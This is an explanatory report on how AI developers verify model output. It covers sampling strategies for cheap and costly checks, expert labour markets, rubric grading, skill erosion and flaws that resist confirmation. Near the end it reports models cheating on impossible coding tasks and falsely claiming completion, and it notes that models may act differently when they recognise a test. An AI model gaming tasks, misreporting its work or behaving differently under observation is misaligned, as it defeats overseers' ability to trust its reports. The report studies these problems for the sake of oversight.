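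There is some evidence that selective review works better in practice. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes 2025 research in which targeted escalation caught about 15% more of the real problems than reviewing everything did, at a false-alarm rate of 1%.

If AI output keeps growing, checking even a well-chosen share of it may overload reviewers. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) proposes limiting the work that enters review in each period and making submission more costly for people who submit more or longer outputs. This protects the time available for each check, but some work has to wait or go unused.

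### Flaws that never reach the costly check

An expensive check can't find flaws in outputs that are never sent to it. In Jain and colleagues' study, the AI system made about 236 mistakes. About 125 of them, more than half, were on sentences that human raters never judged because the system's confidence was above the threshold, so even better raters could not have corrected them.

Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, found that escalation may not help on harder material. They collected human and AI judgements on 3,957 items, including factual questions, plans by AI agents and possible deception. Groups of three people were right 62.5% of the time and Anthropic's Sonnet model 65.3%. The groups and the model made different mistakes, so someone who always knew which to trust would have been right 78.0% of the time.

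The researchers then tried 260 combinations of datasets, confidence measures and pairings of people with models. Even with the best rule for each combination, chosen after seeing the results, accuracy averaged 0.3 percentage points below that of the person or the model alone, whichever was better. The models' stated confidence separated their right answers from their wrong ones with an AUROC of only 0.73 for Sonnet and 0.68 for Gemini.

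Shi and colleagues chose tasks because both people and models often fail on them, so routing might do better on easier ones. In Jain and colleagues' study, the AI's confidence was fairly well calibrated, which probably explains much of the difference. Before relying on escalation, a developer should test whether low confidence in the initial check predicts mistakes on the same kind of output.

Training a model against the cheap check can make this weakness worse, since the flaws that the check misses tend to survive.

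### Random deep checks

The remedy is to send a random sample of outputs to the costly check, including some that the cheap check passed. Suppose a developer has 10,000 outputs, of which 200 have deep flaws, and $100,000 to spend. A perfect check costs $250 per output, so the developer can check 400. A random sample of that size would contain about 8 flawed outputs and give an estimated flaw rate of 2%, with a standard error of √(0.02 × 0.98 / 400), or 0.7 percentage points. About 192 flawed outputs would remain undetected.

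Now suppose the developer first runs a $2 check on every output, which costs $20,000 and leaves enough money for 320 deep checks. The cheap check wrongly flags 2% of sound outputs. The developer deep-checks every flagged output and uses the remaining deep checks on unflagged outputs chosen at random.

| Use of the $100,000 | Deep checks on flagged outputs | Random deep checks | Deep flaws found | Deep flaws left |
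|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random deep checks only | – | 400 | 8 | 192 |
| Cheap check that flags half the deep flaws | 296 | 24 | 100 | 100 |
| Cheap check that flags 2% of deep flaws, the same as for sound outputs | 200 | 120 | 6 | 194 |

A quick check that detects half the deep flaws raises the number found from 8 to 100. If the check can't distinguish deeply flawed outputs from sound ones, the result is slightly worse than with random checking, because the check uses up a fifth of the budget.

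The developer has to check some of the outputs that passed the quick check to learn how many flaws it misses. If 3% of those outputs are flawed, checking 100 of them at random gives about a 95% chance of finding at least one flawed output. If only 1% are flawed, the chance is 63%, and a random sample of 24 would probably contain no flawed outputs.

*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) tested a system in which a cheap AI judge scored every output and a stronger one scored a random sample. When the results suggested that quality had fallen on a topic, the system sampled that topic more heavily. It detected a decline in quality introduced for the test at 21% to 28% of the cost of using the strong judge on everything, though it took longer. A rule that relied on borderline scores from the cheap judge cost 87% to 89% as much as using the strong judge on everything, because the cheap judge couldn't detect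 the decline.

The random sample has to cover each kind of output. When Li pooled all topics, a mild decline in just one topic went undetected even when 30% of outputs were sampled. Pooling diluted the few bad scores with many good ones.

### Combining cheap and costly checks in an estimate

If a quick check is fairly accurate, it can make an estimate of the flaw rate more precise. The developer runs the quick check on all outputs and a thorough check on a random sample, then adjusts the quick check's overall flaw rate by the average difference between the two checks' verdicts in the sample. For example, if the quick check finds flaws in 17% of all outputs, and the thorough check's flaw rate in the sample is 3 percentage points higher than the quick check's, the corrected estimate is 20%.

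Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, derive the best share of outputs to send to the costly check:

p = √[(c₁/c₂) × E/(V − E)]

V is the variance of the costly verdicts, and E is the average squared difference between the two checks. For yes-or-no verdicts, E is the share of outputs on which they disagree. Suppose 20% of outputs have flaws and the checks disagree on 4%. Then V is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, and E is 0.04. If the checks cost $2 and $250 per output, the best share of outputs to give the costly check is about 5%. The developer then gets the same precision for about a third of the cost of using costly checks alone.

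In the example with 200 deep flaws, if the cheap check passes everything, E is 0.02 and V is 0.0196. The formula does not apply because E is larger than V. The cheap check adds nothing to the estimate, so the developer should spend the whole budget on costly checks.

Angelopoulos and colleagues tested the approach by estimating how often GPT-4's answers beat Claude 2.1's, with a small AI model as the cheap rater and a larger one as the costly rater. They reached the same precision with about 40% of the usual budget. Sending more of the uncertain cases to the costly rater worked only slightly better than choosing cases at random, partly because the cheap rater's uncertainty predicted its errors poorly.

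### When an estimate is enough

Estimates are useful for decisions about a whole batch or model, such as whether to release it, train it again or pay for more checking. Their precision depends mainly on the number of checks, not the number of outputs. If the developer had a million outputs with the same flaw rate, 400 random checks would give almost the same standard error, but about 19,992 flaws would remain.

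A rough estimate may not show whether a model has improved. The developer would need about 2,300 checks on each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the flaw rate from 2% to 1% at the usual 5% significance level. At $250 each, the checks would cost more than $1.1 million. If the checks are noisy, repeating them on the same outputs may be a poor use of the money. *Don't Label Twice* (2024) proves that the best way to find the better of two yes-or-no classifiers is to collect one label for each of many cases.

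Estimating the flaw rate isn't enough when every flaw does separate harm. If the 10,000 outputs are medical summaries for different patients, knowing that about 2% are dangerous doesn't protect the 192 patients whose summaries still have flaws. Checking everything would cost $2.5 million, or $12,500 per flaw found, which is worthwhile if an undetected flaw does more harm than that. The cheap check that detects half the deep flaws would lower the cost to about $940 per flaw found, but it would miss the other half.

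A small sample also cannot rule out a rare disaster. If one output in 10,000 would be catastrophic, 400 random checks have only a 4% chance of including such an output.

The flaws that random checks find can still help the developer design a better quick check. Suppose five of the eight come from the same mistake, such as comparing the weight of wet soil with a limit for dry soil. The developer can then search all 10,000 outputs for that mistake. If the sample is representative, the search would find about 125 of the 200 flaws, although no quick check had detected them before.

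## What do AI developers pay for expert checking, and can supply keep up?

The number of deep checks a budget can buy depends largely on what specialists charge. In late 2026, experts who work through Mercor, one of the largest companies supplying them to AI developers, earn roughly $90 to $110 an hour on average. Developers pay about 50% more than that, because Mercor keeps around a third of what it charges. The supply of experts has grown quickly so far, although some specialists seem scarce. Long-term supply depends on whether people still learn to check work that AI systems increasingly do for them.

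### What experts do in post-training

Experts contribute mainly to post-training, the stage that follows a model's general pre-training on huge amounts of text. A profile of Mercor by Contrary Research, which belongs to a venture capital firm, describes four kinds of work:

- Experts write tasks, often with a model answer for the AI system to imitate.
- They grade or rank a model's answers.
- They write rubrics, which are lists of criteria for grading an output.
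- They help build practice environments, where an AI agent attempts a job of many steps and receives a score. An environment for customer service might contain a ticket system, past conversations, a set of help articles and an automatic grader.

Rubrics matter most where software can't determine whether an output is good, as with a financial analysis or an advertisement. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese feature about people who train AI systems, reports that AI companies have paid professionals billions of dollars to write criteria that can serve as a test. A former content marketer, whom the feature calls Katya, joined several hundred people on one Mercor project. They wrote questions that users might ask a chatbot, an ideal answer to each, and a detailed list of what made the answer ideal. Each task took hours, and other workers then reviewed the results.

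Only part of this spending goes to verification. El Cronista's *La última jugada del megamillonario más “escuchado” por Milei* describes Tasha Kozak, a school social worker in Florida whose 40-person Mercor team writes tasks based on fictional cases, such as compiling the developmental history of a pupil who needs an individual education plan. Another team reviews the AI system's answers. In a Mercor listing for biotech scientists, the same people write problems with reference answers and grade a model's attempts.

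The published spending figures don't separate checking from other work. If grading took a quarter of the hours, a share I made up for illustration, $4 million a day in payments to experts would include $1 million for direct checking. The right share is hard to define, because time spent writing a rubric doesn't check any output but makes later checks cheaper.

### What an hour costs

Most public information about pay comes from Mercor itself. The Swedish business site Dagens PS collected rates from Mercor's pages and advertisements, and from chief executive Brendan Foody's interview with Fast Company. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) cites higher rates that Bloomberg found in recruiters' advertisements. The table combines these figures with the biotech listing.

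| Work | Pay per hour | Type of figure |
|---|---|---|
| Simple AI training tasks | $12–25 | Mercor's summary of pay data |
| All AI trainers | $31 | Average from job sites, compiled by Mercor |
| Lawyers | $60–150 | Mercor advertisements |
| Finance experts | $60–180 | Mercor advertisements |
| Biotech scientists | $110–125 | What most Mercor contracts have paid |
| Doctors | $110–250 | Mercor advertisements |
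| Software engineers | Up to $120 | Recruiters' advertisements, October 2026 |
| Condensed matter physicists | $170 | Recruiters' advertisements, October 2026 |
| Civil rights attorneys | Up to $400 | Recruiters' advertisements, October 2026 |

An advertised maximum may be far above what most people earn. Mercor's averages also differ. Its page for experts gave $111 an hour, and Foody told Fast Company the average was about $125. By mid-November 2026, Mercor's home page gave an "average contracted rate" of $90. These figures may average different things. An average across contracts counts a doctor who works one hour a week as much as one who works 20, while an average across hours worked gives the second doctor 20 times the weight.

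Developers pay more than the experts receive. *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂* (茄子, 2026) cites a July report in The Information, based on a financial document, that Mercor passes about two-thirds of its revenue to contractors. The market research firm Sacra puts the share at 60% to 70%. At two-thirds, an hour that earns the expert $90 costs the developer $135, and one that earns $111 costs about $167. The $250 for the deep check in the earlier examples would therefore buy 1.5 to 2 hours of an average expert's time, or 25 minutes from the $400-an-hour attorney at the same markup.

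Developers may also get less expert judgement than they pay for. In Bianet's *Humans in the machine*, a communications expert working for a leading AI developer recalls that the client sharply cut the time allowed for each task and withheld pay for tasks that overran. This is one worker's account, but an evaluator in that position has a reason to skip slow checks. Mint's *Job seekers find a new source of income* cites a Mercor spokeswoman who said the company had caught some contractors using AI to critique the AI. When that happens, the developer doesn't get the independent expert check it paid for. Mercor requires time-tracking software partly to prevent this.

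### How many hours developers buy

Dividing Mercor's daily payments by its average hourly pay gives a rough count of expert hours worked per day. The October 2025 figures come from Contrary Research and the January 2026 figures from Fortune (2026), which took them from Mercor's website.

| Date | Average pay per hour | Payments per day | Implied hours per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | $85 | $1.5 million | 17,600 |
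| January 2026 | $86 | $2 million | 23,300 |
| Between June and November 2026 | $111 | $4 million | 36,000 |
| November 2026 | $90 | $4 million | 44,400 |

Mercor described most of the daily payments as "over" or "more than" these amounts, so the total hours may be higher. It also says that about 30,000 professionals work on its platform each week. If so, they average 8 to 10 hours a week, which fits with experts doing this alongside other jobs. El Cronista mentions a doctor, Melania Poonacha, who works 50 to 60 hours a week at a hospital and about 10 more for Mercor.

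Revenue figures provide a partial check on the payments. Mercor took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, about 91% of it from companies that build foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT. Two-thirds of that revenue is $409 million, or about $2.3 million a day. But sales were rising fast, and by June they had reached an annual rate of $2 billion. The same two-thirds share of that implies payments of about $3.7 million a day, so the claim of more than $4 million a day is plausible for the second half of the year.

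That figure may have been too low by November. NDTV's *At 23, Two Indian-Origin Billionaires Double Wealth, Now Worth $4.2 Billion Each* quotes Foody's claim that gross sales were $250 million in the latest month. If contractors still received two-thirds of that, they earned about $5.5 million a day.

Estimates of the whole market are less certain. An analyst at the data company PitchBook values it at $17 billion or more (Gold, 2026, *This doctor is training AI to do her job*). Contrary Research cites an estimate of $3.8 billion for data labelling in 2024 and a forecast of $17.1 billion for 2030. Either the market reached the 2030 forecast several years early or the two estimates cover different kinds of work.

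### How a rubric reuses an expert's hour

In post-training, a model usually attempts the same task many times. An expert could grade every attempt, or write a rubric once and have another model apply it. As an example with invented numbers, suppose a doctor costs the developer $150 an hour and takes three hours to write a task and its rubric. The doctor would take 20 minutes to grade each answer, while an automated grader would cost two cents per answer.

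| Answers to grade | Doctor grades each one | Rubric and automated grader |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $50 | $450 |
| 10 | $500 | $450 |
| 1,000 | $50,000 | $470 |

The rubric becomes cheaper at the tenth answer and costs less than 1% as much by the thousandth, but only if all the answers are to the same task. Nobody has written a rubric for a user's new question, so rubrics make training and testing much cheaper but help less with checking everyday outputs.

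OpenAI's *HealthBench* (Arora, Wei and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to medicine. It contains 5,000 health conversations, and 262 physicians wrote more than 48,000 criteria for judging a model's replies. Each criterion is worth between −10 and 10 points, with negative points for things a reply shouldn't do. An automated grader checks which criteria the reply meets, adds up their points and divides by the highest possible total.

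For example, suppose a parent asks about a two-month-old baby with a fever, and the rubric has three criteria:

- Tells the parent to seek medical care urgently: 8 points.
- Explains how to take the baby's temperature: 4 points.
- Suggests giving aspirin, which is dangerous for children: −6 points.

A reply that sends the parent to a doctor but also suggests aspirin scores (8 − 6) / 12, or 17%. If the physician hadn't thought to penalize aspirin, the same reply would score 8 / 12, or 67%.

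### What the rubric leaves out

A doctor reading the reply could object to the aspirin even if they hadn't expected it, but a rubric penalises only the flaws its criteria cover. This limit matters more when developers use rubric scores for training than when they use them only for measurement, because training tends to leave unpenalised flaws in place.

General criteria can catch some flaws that a rubric's writer doesn't foresee. Contrary Research describes a Mercor benchmark for shopping, food, gaming and home repairs whose rubrics penalise broken links and claims that the model's web sources don't support. An invented fact can therefore lower the score even if nobody predicted it, provided the grader notices it. A model must also meet the user's main aim before it can earn points for anything else.

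Automated graders make mistakes when they apply criteria. Rubrics in the first version of APEX, Mercor's benchmark of professional work, averaged 29 criteria per task. If a grader judges each criterion correctly 95% of the time and its mistakes are independent, it will get all 29 right for only about 23% of answers. Many small mistakes cancel out in an average over thousands of answers, but a grader that misses one dangerous omission could still approve an answer the expert would have rejected.

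*HealthBench* compared its automated grader, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, with physicians at judging whether replies met particular criteria. The grader's macro F1 score was 0.71, where 1 means perfect agreement and guessing scores about 0.5. In five of the seven areas tested, its verdicts matched the physicians' better than the average physician's did. The physicians agreed with one another 55% to 75% of the time, depending on the category. Replacing a physician with the model therefore lost little accuracy on these criteria, though neither judged them reliably.

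Experts who write a rubric together can settle some disagreements before grading starts. Gold reports that Mercor's experts grade against rubrics they create after consulting others in their field. But graders who share a rubric all apply the same judgement, including any mistake the group made.

### Grading long pieces of work

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) tests models on longer work from 44 occupations, such as legal briefs, engineering plans and nursing care plans. The tasks take an experienced professional about seven hours on average. Experts in the same occupation compared a model's work with a professional's and picked the one they preferred, without knowing which was which. A comparison took more than an hour on average, which would cost at least $135 at the Mercor prices above.

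Two experts agreed on 71% of comparisons, and an automated grader agreed with an expert on 66%, compared with about 50% by chance. If each comparison has one right verdict and graders make independent mistakes, experts would be right about 82% of the time and the automated grader about 75%. A majority vote of three experts would be right about 92% of the time but would cost three times as much as one expert.

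The real graders may have disagreed because they valued different qualities, in which case adding more experts would not have revealed a single right verdict. Running the same automated grader three times would probably help less than consulting three experts, because the grader may repeat its mistakes. *GDPval* also measured experts' overall preferences, and two experts can prefer the same document even though both have missed a serious flaw in it.

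### Is there already a shortage?

Foody told Fast Company that AI developers want three to four times as much expert work as Mercor can supply, according to Dagens PS. Mercor's *AI Trainer Salary* also attributes high pay to limited supply. Both claims come from a company that sells expert labour and has been raising money from investors, and neither page includes data an outsider could use to test them.

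Mercor's own averages cast doubt on a general shortage. Between October 2025 and November 2026, its average pay rose about 6%, from $85 to $90 an hour, while the implied number of hours rose 2.5-fold. With the $111 average in place of $90, pay rose 31% and the hours doubled. If customers wanted several times the available work in most fields, they would probably have bid pay up further. However, the mix of experts may have shifted toward lower-paid professions, which could hide a steep rise in pay for scarce ones.

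Many people who want this work can't get it. According to Bianet, Mercor claims to accept 1% to 2% of applicants, and some people with PhDs have failed to get a contract. Katya's first project suddenly paused after she had worked for two days, and several days later a supervisor announced that it was cancelled. She could have kept working, so demand was the limit in her case. These accounts fit better with a shortage of particular specialists at particular times than with a shortage of educated people. For example, a tax lawyer who would accept $100 an hour can't replace a civil rights attorney who earns $400.

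For a developer who needs a check this week, the roughly 30,000 people who work through Mercor in a given week are a better guide to supply than the size of its network. Mercor claims more than five million experts, while Foody told Fast Company that the company has over 100,000 doctors, lawyers, engineers and scientists. The larger number may include everyone who has registered.

Demand may keep rising because better models make useful tasks harder to write. Bogdan Grechuk, a mathematician at the University of Leicester, trains models for the company Surge AI. He told Fast Company that he designs problems he is convinced no model will solve for two years, then gives them to the latest ChatGPT and gets an answer within half an hour. Suppose a problem takes five hours to write and is useful only if the model fails to solve it. If the model's failure rate drops from half of the problems to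 one in ten, the work needed for each useful problem rises from 10 hours to 50, and its cost rises fivefold at the same hourly pay.

Mercor's home page lists the leading model at 71.5% on a test of accounting tasks but only 27.4% on a test of legal work such as memos and contract edits. The two tests are scored differently, so the gap doesn't measure how much better the model is at accounting, but developers probably still have more to learn from lawyers than from accountants.

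Foody (2026) argues in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* that demand for specialised knowledge will keep growing as models improve. Demand could still fall in some fields. Some researchers think practice environments may partly replace human feedback, according to 茄子. In July, Mercor bought a company that designs these environments. Mercor expects less than a third of its revenue to come from foundation model developers by 2030, but that forecast depends on sales to other businesses growing faster and doesn't imply that developers will spend less.

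### How better tools can weaken human checking

Higher pay can get today's experts to work more hours, but it can't quickly produce new experts or restore skills that people have stopped using. Gan and Gan model an organisation whose staff check work with the help of an automated checker. The organisation decides how much to spend on practice and training, without which the staff's skills fade. Practice is costly because people work more slowly than the software.

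The model measures human skill as the square of d′, and the checker adds its own contribution to it. The next table shows how much one extra unit of human skill improves detection, with the same starting staff in each case and false alarms held at 5%.

| Automated checker | Flaws detected before | Flaws detected after | Gain, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 61% | 11 |
| Weak | 72% | 79% | 7 |
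| Strong | 99.6% | 99.7% | 0.1 |

With the strong checker, extra skill is worth almost nothing on an ordinary day and most when the checker fails. An organisation that weighs the cost of practice against the expected harm from missed errors may therefore let its skills decline when it buys a better checker.

Gan and Gan simulate what happens when the checker works for a long time and then suddenly fails. The organisation bears all the harm from missed errors, so it isn't saving money at someone else's expense.

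| Automated checker | Routine work kept for practice | Errors detected while it works | Errors detected when it first fails | Errors detected ten periods later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less informative | 100% | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.8% |
| Intermediate | 31% | 91.1% | 50.0% | 74.6% |
| More informative | 0% | 99.3% | 21.5% | 71.5% |

The better checker still lowers the organisation's expected costs, because it works most of the time. When it fails, the organisation is weakest at the start, because staff relearn their skills during the failure. After ten periods, the gap between the best-equipped and worst-equipped organisations narrows from about 53 percentage points to 6. An organisation that bears only 30% of the harm has less reason to maintain skills. With the intermediate checker, it detects 23% of errors at the start of a failure, compared with 50% for one that bears all the harm.

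A promise to retrain staff after a failure offers little protection until the training takes effect. Suppose skills fade by 10% per period and new training takes four periods to work. Staff who start with exactly the skill the job requires fall to 73% of it by the fourth period. To stay above the requirement throughout, they would have to start with 37% more skill than the job requires.

All these results come from a simulation with chosen numbers, and they assume that the checker can substitute for human skill. Some tools make skill more valuable. An AI critique, for example, may be most useful to an evaluator who knows enough to recognise when it is wrong. An organisation could find out which kind of tool it has by testing skilled and unskilled people with and without it. If the tool adds more to d′ squared for skilled people, the prediction that better tools lead to less investment in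 skill may fail.

### Evidence from colonoscopy and aviation

The closest real evidence comes from doctors who look for adenomas, bowel growths that can become cancerous. Gan and Gan cite a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues at several medical centres that had introduced AI to help find adenomas. After the introduction, the share of colonoscopies performed without AI in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

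One would expect this if doctors lost skill by relying on AI, but the study was observational. Once they were used to AI, doctors may have put less effort into procedures without it, or the later patients may have had fewer adenomas. An experiment could randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI for several months, then test them all unaided on comparable cases. Testing them again after a period of practice would show whether any lost skill returns.

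Aviation offers weaker evidence of the same kind. In one study of 126 airline pilots, recent flying practice was a better predictor than total flying experience of how well they flew a precision approach by hand. Pilots who practise more may differ in other ways, so this doesn't prove that practice made them fly better.

Regulators in some industries already require regular practice. A licensed operator of a US nuclear reactor must work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts every quarter to keep an active licence. An operator who works fewer must complete 40 hours under supervision before returning to normal duty. To fly a given type of aircraft, US airline pilots must have made at least three take-offs and landings in that type in the previous 90 days.

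Gan and Gan suggest that organisations could adapt such rules for people who check work with automated help. Evaluators would do a minimum amount of unaided checking, take regular tests without the tool, and work under supervision if they fell below the standard. The tests could use outputs with planted flaws. This would take expert hours that developers could otherwise spend on training and testing models, so it would reduce supply now to protect it later.

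### Where future experts come from

People have traditionally learned to judge work by first doing simpler versions of it. A junior lawyer who has summarised hundreds of contracts knows which clauses tend to cause trouble. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) use the term "Missing Junior Loop" for the loss of this training when AI takes over entry-level work. Each firm saves money by automating junior jobs, but together the firms reduce the number of people who will later be able to check AI output.

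The shortage would take years to appear. Suppose a field has 1,000 specialists, 40 of whom retire each year, and training a replacement takes ten years. If firms halve the number of new trainees today, the field stays at 1,000 specialists for a decade because their replacements are already in training. It then shrinks by 20 a year. Even if firms restore the old intake as soon as the decline starts, the additional trainees take ten years to qualify, and by then the field has only 800 specialists. These numbers are invented, but any field with long training would have a similar delay.

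Catalini and colleagues also describe a "Codifier's Curse", in which senior experts turn their knowledge into training data and so help to build their own replacements. Doing this can be sensible for an individual, because the pay is good and other people will probably supply the data anyway. Kozak earns as much from 20 hours a week of AI training as from 40 hours of social work. If models learn enough from her and her colleagues, employers may have less reason in future to train social workers in the parts of the job that models can do.

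Both arguments come from economic theory, and neither measures how much expertise any profession has lost. Firms might keep training juniors because they expect to need senior staff, although each has an incentive to let competitors pay for the training. AI may also speed up learning. Catalini and colleagues expect that practice with AI simulations could shorten the time people need to master a skill, and Gan and Gan cite medical education research in which simulation with deliberate practice taught specific skills better than traditional clinical training did. A trainee lawyer could review 50 AI-written contracts with known flaws in a week and learn immediately which flaws they had missed, whereas flaws in a real contract might go unnoticed for years. But the trainee would only see the kinds of flaw that somebody had thought to include.

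## Which flaws stay unconfirmed however much is spent?

Extra time, expertise and tools do little to confirm a flaw when experts disagree about what counts as one, when it shows only in long-delayed consequences, when testing for it would be dangerous, or when nobody available can follow the explanation. There is evidence that enough spending can overcome some cases of disagreement and delay, but for the most dangerous tests and for arguments beyond human understanding, this is mostly a hope.

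### How often experts disagree

The organisers of the NeurIPS conference have twice had two independent committees review the same papers. In 2014 the committees disagreed about whether to accept 43 of 166 papers (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021, *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*). In 2021 they disagreed on 203 of 882 (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023, *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*). Both times, one committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted.

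Two other sources examine individual experts' judgments. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) used reviews from 46 conferences to calculate how often a second reviewer agreed with the first about which of two papers was better. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed doctors' verdicts on whether AI health answers met particular criteria.

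| Judgement | Disagreement | Expected from random verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Accept or reject a paper, NeurIPS 2014 | 25.9% | 37.5% |
| Accept or reject a paper, NeurIPS 2021 | 23.0% | 35.1% |
| Which of two papers is better | 39.0% | 50% |
| Whether an AI health answer meets a criterion | 22.5% | About 35% |

The last chance figure assumes two doctors who each pass 77% of answers at random, which was the overall pass rate.

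Peer review seems to have stayed about as inconsistent as it was in 2021. *The Review Lottery* (Huang, 2026) estimates that two committees would have disagreed on 20% to 25% of papers at ICLR, a similar conference, between 2017 and 2025, with no robust trend. The estimate comes from a statistical model of public scores and may understate disagreement.

Experts can reach different verdicts without disagreeing about the standard. After the 2021 experiment, the organisers showed committee leaders the other committee's reviews and asked them about the split. In 48% of the answers, the leaders called the paper borderline and saw no real disagreement. In 45% they stood by their own decision, and in 7% they thought the other committee was right. Sometimes one committee had found a problem that the other had missed, such as an incorrect proof. An evaluator can confirm such a flaw by ordinary means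 once someone points it out.

Two papers were harder to decide on because the committees disagreed about whether a flaw was "fatal". The organisers had given authors an example of a fatal flaw, an error in a major result that the authors couldn't easily fix. More checking might show how hard a flaw is to repair, but someone still has to decide how much it matters. The committees agreed on conditions for accepting both papers, but this didn't establish which committee had been right.

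### What disagreement does to a confirmed flaw

If two evaluators who knew everything relevant would still disagree about whether a property is a flaw, the answer depends on which standard is used. The hit rate then has no single value, because people have to choose a standard before they can count the hits. Spending more could show how many experts hold each view, but not which view is correct.

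At NeurIPS 2021, two sets of committees each reviewed the same subset of papers. One set flagged 23 for ethics review and the other flagged 22, with only 3 in common. Capture-recapture would give an estimate of 23 × 22 / 3, or about 169 papers with ethical problems, including 127 that both sets had missed. But Beygelzimer and colleagues say that reviewers were unsure which papers to flag, so the small overlap may reflect disagreement about what counts as an ethical problem rather than missed problems.

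*Publishing Without Journals* (2026) describes an older experiment in which researchers resubmitted published papers to the same journals. Nine of the papers went through review again, and the journals rejected eight, mostly for "serious methodological flaws". The first reviewers may have missed real flaws, or the second group may have applied a stricter standard. Someone would have to examine each alleged flaw to find out.

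*APRES* (2026) found that committees of AI models can be more consistent than human ones, but that doesn't make their verdicts right. Cortes and Lawrence point out that two committees could agree perfectly if both chose papers by number of references.

### Which disagreements more work can settle

Some disagreement seems to come from missing information. Borgohain and Mariathas found that doctors split on 28.0% of cases where the health question lacked context or was ambiguous, compared with 13.4% where only the medicine itself was uncertain and 13.2% where there was no uncertainty. Adding context might therefore make some disputed flaws possible to confirm. However, the study didn't supply the missing information and ask doctors to grade again, and these categories explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

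Experts also contradict their own earlier judgements. In research that Borgohain and Mariathas cite, pathologists who looked at the same biopsies twice repeated their diagnosis only 53% of the time when the cells were abnormal but not clearly cancerous. Random inconsistency of this kind tends to cancel out over several judgements, so in these cases confirming a flaw is probably expensive rather than impossible.

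Discussion has had mixed results. In *Beyond Majority Vote* (2026), a fact-checker and a medical expert re-examined suspected medical errors. In one example, the expert changed a verdict of "no error" after reading comments on the case, but in another the two still disagreed. In *Decide less, communicate more* (2025), five experts checked the same five medical claims against the same research abstracts. Their agreement stayed low even after several rounds of feedback had improved the instructions. In 20 of the 25 judgements, the expert found no relevant abstract, so settling those claims might require more evidence or a new study.

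Splitting a verdict into parts can show where experts differ. Cortes and Lawrence estimate that about half of the variation in NeurIPS scores, after correcting for generally harsh or generous reviewers, came from individual opinion. They suggest scoring clarity, rigour, significance and originality separately, but don't test this. Suppose two reviewers both give a paper 9 for originality and 4 for rigour, and a paper needs 6 overall to be accepted. If one reviewer puts 70% of the weight on originality and the other 30%, their totals are 7.5 and 5.5, so they reach opposite verdicts although they disagree only about the weights. The organisers could then choose the weights, which would make decisions more consistent but wouldn't prove that the chosen standard was right.

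### Flaws that show only in distant consequences

Waiting can confirm flaws that no amount of immediate checking would. Nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted that light travels through a substance called aether, until experiments in 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905 led physicists to abandon the idea. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, use this example to show how repeated testing corrects mistaken judgements. They add that such testing works less well in fields such as psychology, where hypotheses are harder to verify.

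People may still disagree about what the consequences mean once they are known. Seven years after the 2014 conference, Cortes and Lawrence compared papers' review scores with their citations and found no significant correlation for accepted papers (0.05) and a weak one for rejected papers (0.22). One rejected paper had more citations than all but two of the accepted ones. The reviewers may have undervalued it, but citations measure influence rather than soundness, so they don't confirm that the rejection was a mistake.

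Some predictions would stay unsettled even after their deadline. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 forecasters and specialists who disagreed about AI. The concerned group estimated a 20% chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning one that ends humanity or permanently ruins its prospects. The sceptical group estimated 0.12%.

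If no catastrophe happens by 2100, that outcome will favour the sceptics' forecast by a factor of only 1.25, because they gave it a probability of 99.88% and the concerned group gave it 80%. A catastrophe would favour the concerned group's forecast by a factor of about 167, but too late for anyone to use the result. Short-term forecasts are easier to score, but a good record on them may not carry over to unprecedented events.

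### Tests too dangerous to run

Waiting for a flaw's consequences to reveal it doesn't help when those consequences are the harm that the check should prevent. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a note for researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute, describes a trade-off between a test's directness and its safety. To test whether an AI system can make money, a developer could give it a virtual trading account, then a real one, then a company to run. Each step gives better evidence and puts more at risk, but a failure might be survivable even at the last step.

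The note argues that alignment research, which tries to make AI systems reliably act as their developers intend, may have no comparable series of steps. The most direct test of a method for aligning superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) would be to build a superintelligence and see whether it causes a catastrophe.

Safe simulations can already confirm some flaws in current models. Bowkis and colleagues cite tests in which AI developers gave their models impossible coding tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported finishing the task in 29% of samples. Because the tasks were impossible, an evaluator could reject any claim of success without reading the code.

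A good result in a simulation is weaker evidence, because a model that recognises a test may behave differently outside it. For example, an AI agent designing a test for hidden objectives might name the file `scheming_test.py`, which would reveal the test's purpose to the model. Bowkis and colleagues also warn that methods developed on today's models may fail on systems that surpass people.

How serious this is depends partly on how abruptly AI systems change. A commenter on the note is reassured because progress has been rapid but continuous. If each model resembles the last, tests on one give useful evidence about the next. According to the note, differing views on continuity may be one source of disagreement about whether alignment research can keep up.

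### Explanations nobody available can follow

People often rely on arguments they can't follow. Another commenter on *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* recalls that US Army officials had to take physicists' word on whether an atomic bomb could ignite the atmosphere. Other physicists could check the calculation, so confirming an error in it meant finding the right people.

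The commenter suggests dividing a long argument among specialists but "wouldn't bet the world on it". Each specialist may approve their own part even though the parts don't fit together, as with the lawyer and chemist who both missed the mistake about wet soil.

Formal proofs in Lean and training that rewards legible solutions have made some mathematics easier to check, but those results don't cover informal arguments that depend on unfamiliar concepts. In the 2025 essay *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith thinks it would be hard for AI assistance to enable average crowdworkers to evaluate new string theory research.

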